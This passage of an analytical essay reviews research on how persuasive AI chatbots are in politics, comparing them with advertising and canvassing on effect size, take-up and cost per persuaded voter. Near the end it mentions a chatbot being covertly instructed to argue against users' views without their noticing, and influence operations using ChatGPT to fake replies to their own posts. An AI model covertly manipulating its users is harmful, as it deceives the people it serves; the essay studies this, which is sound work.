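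Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, objects that the study overstates its results. The donations were fractions of a pound, and people may decide differently about larger sums. AppcoUK's record supports this objection, since the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, more than 36 times the largest possible donation in the experiment. Canvassers may also have skills that matter more when they ask for more money.

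The petition experiments partly address whether the effect holds at higher stakes, because the researchers randomly varied the bonus from 50 pence to £4. Across all the bonuses, the conversations increased donations by 8 pence, or 4.9% of the bonus. For bonuses of £2 and £4, the increase was larger in pence, at 12 pence, but slightly smaller as a share of the bonus, at about 4%. Even a pound has some value to people who take surveys for about £12 an hour, since they need five minutes to earn it.

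Linch is nevertheless right about the main point. A range of 50 pence to £4 provides little evidence about a gift of £40, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the £1 decision as "low-stakes". The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends to decisions with a small real cost, but we don't know whether it extends to large or regular donations.

### Telling researchers what they want to hear

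Demand effects could have inflated all of these results. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of Lin and colleagues' study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so cooperative ones may have played along. Stubborn participants may also have resisted on purpose, which would make the effect look too small.

Demand effects can still widen the gap between two opposed chatbots, because polite participants would favour Harris more after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot and Trump more after talking to the pro-Trump one. Comparing chatbots that argue for the same side is more informative. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian and Polish experiments, for example, telling the chatbots to avoid facts shrank the gaps by more than half, although participants could presumably still tell which candidate the chatbot supported. If they had only been giving the answer they thought was expected,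 the gap should have stayed about the same. By this reasoning, demand effects explain at most about 4 of the 10 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. They could explain more if people feel more obliged to give the expected answer when the case is well argued.

Researchers can also try to hide the purpose of the conversation. In the petition experiments, the chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, though participants could probably guess after several messages about the same petition. Researchers could test the influence of guessing more directly by telling a random half of the participants the expected result. If their answers were no different from everyone else's, guessing would be unlikely to explain much of the change in ratings.

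Pleasing the researchers costs participants money when the outcome is a donation rather than a rating on a slider. But participants know that the researchers can see what they donate, and some may be willing to give up 20 pence to look generous. Such small stakes therefore leave some room for demand effects, and they also make it harder to generalize to larger donations.

Researchers can also ask again later, in a survey that appears unrelated to the first. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans talked with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Some of these conversations made people feel warmer toward the opposing party. At least four weeks later, the researchers invited participants to what looked like an unrelated study, and 82% took part.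 All but one of the effects had disappeared. The original answers may have been partly politeness, but real changes of opinion also fade, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

An effect that lasts is easier to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect a small part of their AI's effect on attitudes after a median of ten months. Politeness alone is unlikely to explain this, because participants would have had to remember which side the AI had taken on a particular policy and still want to please the researchers almost a year later. The part of the effect that faded, however, could have included some politeness as well as some genuine persuasion.

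## Comparison with political advertising and canvassing

Whether an effect of a few scale points is large depends partly on what campaigns already achieve by other means. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and write that the chatbot results suggest AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". But their advertising figure comes from experiments on voters during real election campaigns, while the chatbot results come from paid study participants who answered questions minutes after the conversation. These differences between the studies, rather than AI, explain at least part of the gap.

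### Where "near zero" comes from

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the main source for the claim that campaigns barely persuade anyone. It combines 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign lists the voters it hopes to persuade and contacts a random selection of them. Researchers later ask people in both the selected group and the rest how they will vote. Some researchers instead randomize whole precincts and compare the official vote counts.

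When campaigns contacted people in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. An effect of 0.13 points means one extra vote for about every 800 people contacted.

Wherever they could, Kalla and Broockman used the effect on people whom the campaign actually reached, so the effect can't be small only because most people throw the leaflet away or don't open the door. In their own nine experiments, canvassers from the organization Working America asked voters face to face which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it, which is close to what Lin and colleagues' chatbots did. The average effect of these conversations was also about zero.

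The figure of 0.13 is less reliable than one might expect from the number of experiments. The averaging method gives more weight to more precise experiments, and the published confidence intervals imply that a single mail experiment, with an effect of 0.01 points, supplies about 70% of the total weight. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That average is still small, but the interval includes an effect of one extra vote per hundred contacts. The evidence on television advertisements is particularly limited, with only two of the 29 estimates, −0.4 and 1.2 points, each with a margin of error of about 2 points or more.

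*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on online political advertising. The researchers recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, they replaced all political advertisements in some users' feeds with non-political ones. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Donald Trump, vote choice or any of the other main outcomes.

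"No detectable effect" does not mean "no effect", however. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Seeing the Facebook advertisements shifted people's scores towards their own party's candidate by an estimated 0.020, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. Switching from one candidate to the other changes a person's score by 2, so 0.020 corresponds to one switcher per hundred users, and the upper limit to about two. An effect of that size would matter a great deal to a campaign. The paper also gives an upper limit for effects on turnout of "0.0069 percentage points", but this is almost certainly a proportion, which makes it 0.69 percentage points.

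The experiment also provides little evidence about how well an advertisement persuades an opponent, because people mostly saw advertisements from the party they already supported. Of the presidential advertisements in the Facebook control group, 46% were requests for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements more directly by randomizing them across precincts and measuring the Democratic vote share. They again found only a small effect.

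### When campaigns do change votes

Kalla and Broockman attribute the lack of persuasion in general elections to party labels and competing messages. By late autumn, voters have heard the main arguments from both sides in the news, and those who know nothing about a candidate can still vote by party. In a primary, by contrast, all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure has no party label.

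Campaigns do seem to be more effective in ballot measure contests and primaries. The average effect was 3.2 percentage points for ballot measures (interval 1.4 to 5.0) and 4.5 points for primaries. Kalla and Broockman call both results clear and significant, but the interval for primaries is −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. The seven estimates in the primary average range from 0.4 to 42.3 points. The highest, from an experiment in which the candidate knocked on doors in person, has an interval from 5 to 80.

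Most chatbot experiments on policy resemble a ballot measure more than a presidential race, because participants judge a proposal that has no party's name on it. The ballot-measure figure of 3.2 is therefore a better benchmark from real campaigns than the presidential figure of 0.13, and it is about 25 times as large.

Timing also matters. Campaign contact more than two months before a general election had an average effect of 2.1 points when researchers measured it immediately, although the interval around this estimate also just includes zero. A television campaign in one of these experiments gained 5.4 points at first, and a mail campaign in another gained 3.0. Both effects had vanished when the researchers measured again later.

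Some voters can also be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, a summary of the research for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America used early experiments to find which groups responded to its canvassers. In one state, concentrating on those groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

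Canvassing can also have lasting effects on attitudes that are not about candidates. Broockman and Kalla's *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) reports a field experiment in Florida in which canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes and encouraged them to think about a time when others had judged them for being different. Three months later, these voters still had more favourable attitudes toward transgender people than the control group. The same two researchers therefore found an effect lasting months in one set of doorstep conversations and no effect in another. Conversations about prejudice and about a Senate race differ in both content and technique, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered, but they do rule out a general claim that canvassing works or doesn't work.

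### Advertisements in survey experiments

Researchers have also tested advertisements in survey experiments where everyone in the persuasion group has to see the message. These experiments are a fairer benchmark than field experiments because the chatbot studies also require exposure.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and showed them real campaign advertisements or, in the control group, an advertisement for car insurance. The average political advertisement moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a 1–5 scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically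 significant. A later *Errata* corrects eight figures in the paper, but neither of these.

Campaigns also run such tests themselves. Swayable, a technology company, conducted 146 survey experiments with 617 video advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning groups around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The complete archive is open to researchers, so campaigns could not hold back disappointing results. Participants watched an advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement and then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate, from 0 to 10. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the average effects were:

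| Election | Average effect of one advertisement |
|---|---|
| Congress and other offices, 2018 | 2.3 scale points |
| Congress and other offices, 2020 | 1.2 scale points |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 scale points |

The effects were smallest for the best-known candidates. This fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation, because voters can learn something new about a candidate for Congress from a 30-second video but hardly anything new about Donald Trump. The three groups of advertisements also differed in other ways, so familiarity may not be the only reason.

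Even when participants must see an advertisement and answer questions immediately afterward, a single advertisement for or against a presidential candidate moves them by only about one point out of 100. The choice of topic accounts for much of the difference between the "near zero" effects reported for advertising and the double-digit effects reported for chatbots.

### The claim that chatbots are several times as effective

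Lin and colleagues describe the effects they found on candidate preference as "larger than typically observed" from video advertisements. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in 2016 and 2020.

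The advertising figure in this comparison is reasonable, since the results above average about one scale point. But the 3.9 covers only people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, while the advertising figure covers everyone who watched. Coppock and colleagues found similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the advertising average for opponents alone might not have been much higher. Still, it is safer to compare averages that include all participants in both cases.

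Among all participants, each chatbot accounted for about 1.5 points of the 2.9-point difference. This figure is more comparable to the results of the advertising experiments, which compared each advertisement with a neutral video. By this measure, chatbots would be 1.2 to 1.8 times as effective as advertisements, depending on whether one uses the 2016 or the 2020 advertising figure. The result is similar for vote intentions. Halving the differences in stated support that Lin and colleagues found gives 1.5 percentage points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump, compared with 0.7 for the 2016 advertisements.

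These ratios are rough because the two projects used different samples in different elections, and because Lin and colleagues asked people to choose between two candidates while Coppock and colleagues asked for an opinion of one. The margin of error for the 2016 advertisements alone is about ±1 point, nearly as large as the effect. The data are compatible with chatbots being anywhere from no more effective than advertisements in a US presidential race to several times as effective.

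The effects in Canada and Poland were much larger, about 5 points for each chatbot. Dividing these by the American figure for advertising would be a mistake, because an advertisement for Mark Carney might also have worked better in Canada than one for Harris did in the US.

The worst mismatch is between a survey experiment on policy opinions and a field experiment on votes. The survey effect can be about 100 times as large entirely because participants are asked about a policy rather than a candidate, have to watch the message, and give their answers immediately. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, which involved no AI, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. That is about 100 times the 0.13 percentage points that Kalla and Broockman reported for campaigns. In the 2026 British project, the leading AI models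 moved people 13.9 scale points on policy stances. Dividing this by 0.13 gives a similar ratio, which does not show that AI is 100 times as persuasive as a campaign.

### Chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment

The best way to avoid such mismatches is to randomly assign people from one sample to a chatbot, an advertisement or a control group, and ask them all the same question. Chen and colleagues object to Lin and colleagues' benchmark because an effect from one population and setting may not carry over to another.

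Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 5,198 people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about benefits for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video on the topic, or watched an unrelated video. Drawing on training materials from canvassing research, including Broockman and Kalla's, the researchers instructed the chatbot to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions. In the video, a teacher talked about excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose it because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study.

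The chatbot moved people by 0.36 on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35, or about 9 points out of 100 each. When 3,412 people answered again five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, so the chatbot had no advantage over the video at either time.

Because political advertisements are usually shorter than three minutes, the second experiment used campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot and the videos converted almost exactly the same share of people. On the full five-point scale, the videos were ahead by 0.06 of a step, or 1.5 points out of 100.

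In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, four newer models raised support for lower college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The models' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The average lead of 6.8 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbots were about 1.5 times as effective as the video.

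The second topic in that project, the minimum wage, provides weaker evidence. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from their 2025 experiment, where a video against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. They gave more weight to participants who resembled the new sample, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points is 2.3 times the adjusted estimate but only 1.4 times the original. The size of the adjustment is surprising because the two samples differed only slightly on the characteristics used to make it. The comparison also isn't randomized, since nobody in the 2026 project watched the advertisement.

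Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead to recent gains in the general capabilities of AI models. This may be right, but the length of the chatbots' writing and their instructions changed too. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words in the 2026 project's first experiment, compared with 258 and 281 in the two earlier ones. The new instructions dropped the canvassing techniques and told the chatbot either simply to persuade or to use information. To isolate the effect of newer models, researchers would have to give old and new models the same instructions and limit them to the same length.

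A single video is also weak evidence about advertising in general. In Swayable's tests, the true effects of advertisements had a standard deviation of about half their average, so advertisements 50% better than average were common. If videos about policy vary as much and the one on immigration was typical, a good advertisement would have an effect of about 20 percentage points, the same as the chatbots. The researchers left the video out of the project's second experiment, in November 2025, because they considered the question settled.

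The table below lists the main estimates. Those with the same letter are comparable, at least roughly.

| Message | Setting | Outcome | Delay | Average effect | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact, last two months before a general election | Field | Vote choice | Up to about two months | 0.13 percentage points | A |
| Six weeks of political advertisements on Facebook, 2020 | Field | Reported vote | Up to two weeks after the election | About 1 switcher per 100 users, not significant | A |
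| Campaign contact on ballot measures | Field | Vote choice | Varied | 3.2 percentage points | None |
| Presidential advertisement, 2016 | Survey | Opinion of a candidate | Minutes | 1.2 scale points | B |
| Presidential advertisement, 2020 | Survey | Likelihood of voting for a candidate | Minutes | 0.8 scale points | B |
| Chatbot for Harris or Trump, 2024 | Survey | Preference between candidates | Minutes | About 1.5 scale points | B |
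| Three-minute video on immigration | Survey | Policy opinions | Minutes / five weeks | 9 / 5 scale points | C |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration | Survey | Policy opinions | Minutes / five weeks | 9 / 5 scale points | C |
| Short video on immigration | Survey | Share in favour | Minutes | 13.5 percentage points | D |
| Four newer models on immigration | Survey | Share in favour | Minutes | 20.3 percentage points | D |
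| Short video on the minimum wage, adjusted | Survey | Share opposed to an increase | Minutes | 5.9 percentage points | E |
| Four newer models on the minimum wage | Survey | Share opposed to an increase | Minutes | 13.6 percentage points | E |
| Leading AI models on ten UK policy stances | Survey | Policy opinions | Minutes | 13.9 scale points | None |

Only groups C and D compare a chatbot with a video within a single randomized experiment. Group A includes no chatbot because none of these projects measured how a conversation with AI affects real votes.

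### Minutes of attention

A chatbot conversation also takes much more of a person's time than an advertisement. The US election chats lasted about six minutes, according to AEI, while a political advertisement usually lasts 30 or 60 seconds. Advertisements therefore have the larger effect per minute, even though the chatbots had the larger effect overall. A chatbot for Harris or Trump that gains 1.5 points in six minutes gains 0.25 points per minute. An advertisement that gains 0.8 points in a minute or less gains at least three times as much per minute.

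The video also gained more per minute in the immigration experiment, although the chatbots had the larger total effect. People read silently at about 240 words a minute and type at perhaps 40, so reading the chatbot's 614 words and typing the participant's 68 would take a little over four minutes. The chatbots gained about 5 percentage points per minute, and the video gained at least 13.5.

An effect per minute can be as misleading as an effect per message, because the first minute of persuasion probably has the largest effect. Twelve viewings of a 30-second advertisement would probably not move people twelve times as far as one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, a 200-word text, which takes less than a minute to read, had about two thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. The text would therefore have a much larger effect per minute, even though the conversation persuaded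 people more.

A fairer comparison would give both sides the same amount of time. The first experiment in the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues comes close, although the researchers didn't design it for this purpose. At the same reading and typing speeds, the typical chat took about three and a half minutes and the video took three. The two were equally persuasive. But the experiment covered only one topic, used a video with a strong record and tested a model from 2024, so a current model might well be more persuasive than a video in the same amount of time.

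Campaigns rarely rely on a single advertisement. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American saw 8.4 political television advertisements a week in the last 60 days of earlier presidential campaigns. At 30 seconds each, that adds up to about 36 minutes, or six times the length of a chat in the US election experiment.

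## Who would have the conversation outside a study

Television viewers see campaign advertisements just by leaving the set on. A conversation with a chatbot takes more effort, because a person has to notice the offer, decide to reply and keep typing. The experiments above avoided this obstacle by paying participants to hold the conversation.

Researchers call this design forced exposure because everyone in the persuasion group has to see the message or hold the conversation. A campaign can't force anyone to take part, so its results also depend on take-up, the share of people offered a conversation who engage with it.

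### Receiving and accepting a message

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance.

There are practical reasons for this. If one person in a hundred replied to a chatbot, researchers would have to contact a million people to get 10,000 conversations. The people who replied would also differ from those who didn't, so researchers would have to randomize the offer and count everyone who received it, whether or not they replied. The result would be the average effect on everyone offered a conversation, which depends on both of Zaller's steps:

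average effect on everyone offered a conversation = take-up × average effect on those who hold it

Suppose that a conversation moves people by 10 scale points on average. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted with chatbot texts. Only about 17 of every 1,000 targeted voters would move, so the average effect on all of them would be 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. If ratings have an SD of 30, a field experiment that didn't collect ratings beforehand would need about a million people to detect this effect reliably.

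This calculation assumes that people who reply to a campaign are as easy to persuade as study participants. They may be harder to persuade, because some will already support the candidate and others will reply only to complain. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts of their study conversations with chats they had obtained through ads on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The study participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage.

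The effect on people who reply could also be larger than in a study, because they may have a real question about the candidate and nobody is paying them to stay. Tadepalli, who presents the result as disappointing, reports that 10–20% of those who replied to the midterm campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more. The average conversation in the 2025 British project lasted nine minutes, though an hour of occasional texting may not involve more reading than those nine minutes did.

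The formula also assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. A text that names a candidate might work like a small advertisement, or it might annoy people. If the 98.3% who didn't reply became less favourable by just under 0.2 scale points on average, that would cancel the entire gain.

### How many people reply

Other campaigns and researchers have reported similar take-up:

| Offer | Number contacted | Response | Take-up |
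|---|---|---|---|
| Texts before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election, 2026 | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied | About 0.9% |
| Texts from the company Vector Political, 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% of texts |
| Texts from one midterm campaign, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 for a chat | 8,253 people | 102 wrote at least one message, 73 at least two | 1.2% and 0.9% |

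The first row comes from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Defend Our Courts, the group that sent the texts, wanted to elect the liberal judge Chris Taylor and contacted only voters it had identified as undecided. These voters presumably had more reason than most to ask questions, but fewer than one in a hundred replied.

Vendors sometimes give higher figures. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* gives reply rates of 5–10% alongside the Vector Political totals in the table, which imply about 1%. Both can be right if the company texted the same people several times. If 500,000 people each received five texts and 25,000 of them had a conversation, take-up would be 5% of people but only 1% of texts. The formula uses the share of people.

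A more capable chatbot may do little to raise these figures. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone answers. Voters therefore decide whether to reply before seeing how well the chatbot argues. Many of them also dislike political texts. One Ohio voter told NPR that she got up to five a day and was "super, super annoyed".

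The last row of the table is the source of a widely repeated figure. In August 2026, *Science* published a news feature on AI persuasion, *Powers of Persuasion*. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), the feature describes an experiment in which Yale researchers used Facebook ads to offer 8,000 people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI, and only 73 did so for at least two rounds. The numbers match those in the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues.

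This figure measures how well one advertisement recruited people, not their opinion of AI, so it doesn't show that 99% of people refuse to discuss politics with an AI. Many of the 8,253 people probably scrolled past the advertisement without reading it, as they would have done with an offer to talk to a human. The figure would also have been lower without the offer of a dollar. The researchers had first run an advertisement that offered no payment, which cost them $3.63 in advertising per conversation, compared with $0.94 when they offered the dollar. If both advertisements cost about the same per viewer, only about 0.3% of viewers started a conversation without being paid.

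### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used these trials to estimate whether a campaign would do better to spend its money on chatbots or on ordinary advertisements. The calculation divides the cost of reaching a person by the chance of persuading that person:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect on a person reached

The estimate of the lasting effect comes from the researchers' first survey experiment. Both the chatbot and the video raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. A "persuaded voter" in this calculation is someone who supports a policy a month after the conversation. The researchers also call these people "votes", but they didn't measure how anyone voted.

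People watch a video less attentively at home than in a paid study, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. Practitioners told them that 1,000 viewings cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. At 0.0005 persuaded voters per viewing, that is $100 per persuaded voter.

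For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole 5-point effect would remain, and tried three ways of finding people to talk to. The costs below include 5 cents per conversation for running the AI model:

| Recruitment | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $199.74 on advertising | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $96.35 on advertising, $168 on gift cards | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
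| Prolific | Payments to participants and fees | Estimated | $2.39 | $48 |

The middle estimate counts everyone who wrote at least one message. Counting only the 73 people who wrote two or more would raise the cost from $53 to about $73. The published version of the paper, in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, has almost the same overall range as the original, $48 to $75, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

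These figures appear to show that chatbots are cheaper, but this result depends almost entirely on the choice of 1% for the advertisement. Here is the same calculation with other values from the experts' range:

| Share of the video's effect that remains outside a study | Lasting effect of one viewing | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the simulation | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
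| 2% | 0.1 percentage points | $50 |
| 14%, the median answer | 0.7 percentage points | $7 |
| 60%, the highest answer | 3 percentage points | Under $2 |

If slightly more than 2% of the video's effect remains, the advertisement is cheaper than any of the chatbot options. With the median answer, the chatbot options cost about seven to ten times as much as the advertisement. Google's own figures for the price of advertising, from $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 viewings, would reduce the $100 to between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect remained.

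Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently. They wanted to know whether chatbots pose a much greater threat than existing methods, so it was cautious to choose assumptions that favoured the chatbots. The same assumptions are a poor basis for claiming that AI has made persuasion cheaper. Some difference is still reasonable, since a person typing replies is paying more attention than one waiting for a YouTube video to start. But if the chatbot had only half as much effect outside a study, its cost would double to between $96 and $148.

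### How far a campaign could scale this up

Prolific is the cheapest way to find people, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the US, so persuading 5% of them would mean 5,500 people. A Meta campaign could reach far more. If 130 million American adults, about half the total, saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate as the first 8,253, about 1.1 million would write at least two messages, and 57,000 of those would be persuaded.

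Chen and colleagues consider ordinary advertising easier to scale, and estimate that a month on YouTube would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The Meta campaign would persuade more people in total, but only because it would reach three times as many. The two methods have almost the same average effect per person who sees the advertisement, at 0.044 percentage points for the chatbot (5 points on 0.9% of viewers) and 0.05 for the video.

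The Meta estimate is probably too high. A university ran the advertisement, and people respond to universities more often than to other senders. Advertising platforms also tend to show advertisements first to the people most likely to respond, so take-up would probably fall as the campaign expanded to reach half the country.

### More persuasive models

The simulation uses an experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were about 1.5 times as effective as a video on the same immigration policy. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. If the larger effect fades at the same rate, the lasting effect would be 7.5 percentage points instead of 5, and the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to $32–$49. The Meta campaign would persuade about 86,000 people instead of 57,000.

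This is a useful improvement for a campaign, but it wouldn't make chatbots cheaper than advertisements if the experts' median answer is right. To match $7 per persuaded voter, a $2.39 conversation would need a lasting effect of about 33 percentage points. Cheaper AI would hardly help, because running the model costs only 5 cents per conversation. The rest is spent on finding people and, in some cases, paying them.

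The share of people who talk to a persuasive chatbot has much more room to grow than the share of those people it persuades. A chatbot that already persuades 20 people in a hundred can't become ten times as effective, but the share of people who talk to it could in principle rise from 1% to 10%. Huxiu reports that Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, suspects people's openness to persuasion is already closer to its upper limit than its lower one. If Willer is right, future changes in the total effect will depend mostly on how many people talk to persuasive chatbots.

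### Dislike of AI outreach

People may be less willing to talk to a campaign if they know that a machine will answer. Many voters will know, because campaigns in California and North Dakota have to disclose the use of a virtual assistant in their first message. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge contact from a campaign that wanted to discuss a political issue they found important. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether people would talk to a human or a chatbot.

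In both countries, participants found outreach by AI less acceptable, more threatening to their autonomy and less beneficial than outreach by a human. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns and had a worse opinion of the organization responsible. Outreach that aimed to persuade scored worse on all five measures than outreach that aimed to inform.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not report a consistent AI penalty on the experiment's sixth measure, willingness to take part, so their results don't establish that AI lowers take-up. The results are better evidence that contact by AI can harm a campaign's reputation, including among people who never reply. Participants also judged a description rather than a real message, and someone who disapproves of chatbots in general may still answer one that offers to explain a ballot measure.

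Once a conversation has begun, whether people think they are talking to a machine seems to make little difference to how much they are persuaded. In the first experiment of Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. The two versions were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. An AI label may therefore affect whether people receive a message without changing how much it persuades them.

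### Conversations that people start themselves

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easy and that the main obstacle is getting their attention. Tadepalli agrees and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

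The evidence for the bottleneck is strong where a campaign or a foreign government contacts strangers. The effects in the experiments could still be real, though Tadepalli suggests otherwise by answering "no" to whether persuasion in studies translates to the real world. When nobody notices an operation, we can't learn from it how people would respond if they did. Tadepalli also cites the 2026 midterm results, but we can't use them to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that moved voters.

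The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that many people already talk to chatbots without anyone recruiting them. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, reports that voters increasingly turn to AI for election information. Evertune, an AI-marketing company, estimated in 2026 that people send chatbots 650,000 prompts about politics every week, mainly through ChatGPT and Google, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. Two weeks of this would produce 1.3 million prompts. That is more than the number of conversations Chen and colleagues expected from advertising to half of American adults, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because one conversation can include several prompts.

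The estimate is also uncertain. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned it, and both companies may benefit if campaigns take chatbots seriously. The estimate is surprisingly low for such popular products. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of about 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. Even at that level of use, 650,000 prompts a week would be less than one political prompt a day for every thousand daily users. Either people rarely ask about politics, or Evertune defined political prompts narrowly.

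If people start the conversation themselves, the largest cost in the simulation disappears. A conversation costs 5 cents to run, so a lasting effect of 5 percentage points would bring the cost per persuaded voter down to $1. But ordinary chatbots don't have instructions to argue for a candidate. When Evertune tested them, they declined to endorse anyone or predict a winner. Campaigns could still influence the answers through their websites. When asked about the Georgia Senate race, chatbots often cited the website of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. None of the experiments described here measured how much such answers change people's opinions.

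Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone who gains control of one, could instruct it to persuade its many existing users. Whoever did this would not need to pay for users' attention, but might have to make the chatbot argue subtly enough that users didn't notice and leave. In an eight-week experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views whenever the topic came up had only a small effect on their opinions.

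## Whether repeated conversations add up or fade

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could encounter its arguments hundreds of times a year. If one conversation a week moved her by 4 points and the shifts simply added up, she would move 208 points in a year on a 100-point scale. The shifts must stop adding up at some point, but that could happen after two conversations or after twenty. We can't tell which from most of the experiments above, because they measured the effect of a single conversation.

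### The argument that small effects accumulate

The best-known argument for taking small effects seriously comes from baseball. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the psychologist Robert Abelson asked how much a player's skill matters to whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat. He assumed that players get a hit in 27% of their turns on average, and that their individual averages have an SD of 2.5 percentage points. The share of the variation that comes from skill is then

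0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73) = 0.0032

or about a third of 1%. The rest is luck, as far as this calculation goes. But a regular player bats about 550 times in a season. One who gets a hit 30% of the time will finish with about 165 hits, and one who manages 25% will finish with about 138, which is a large difference between two players.

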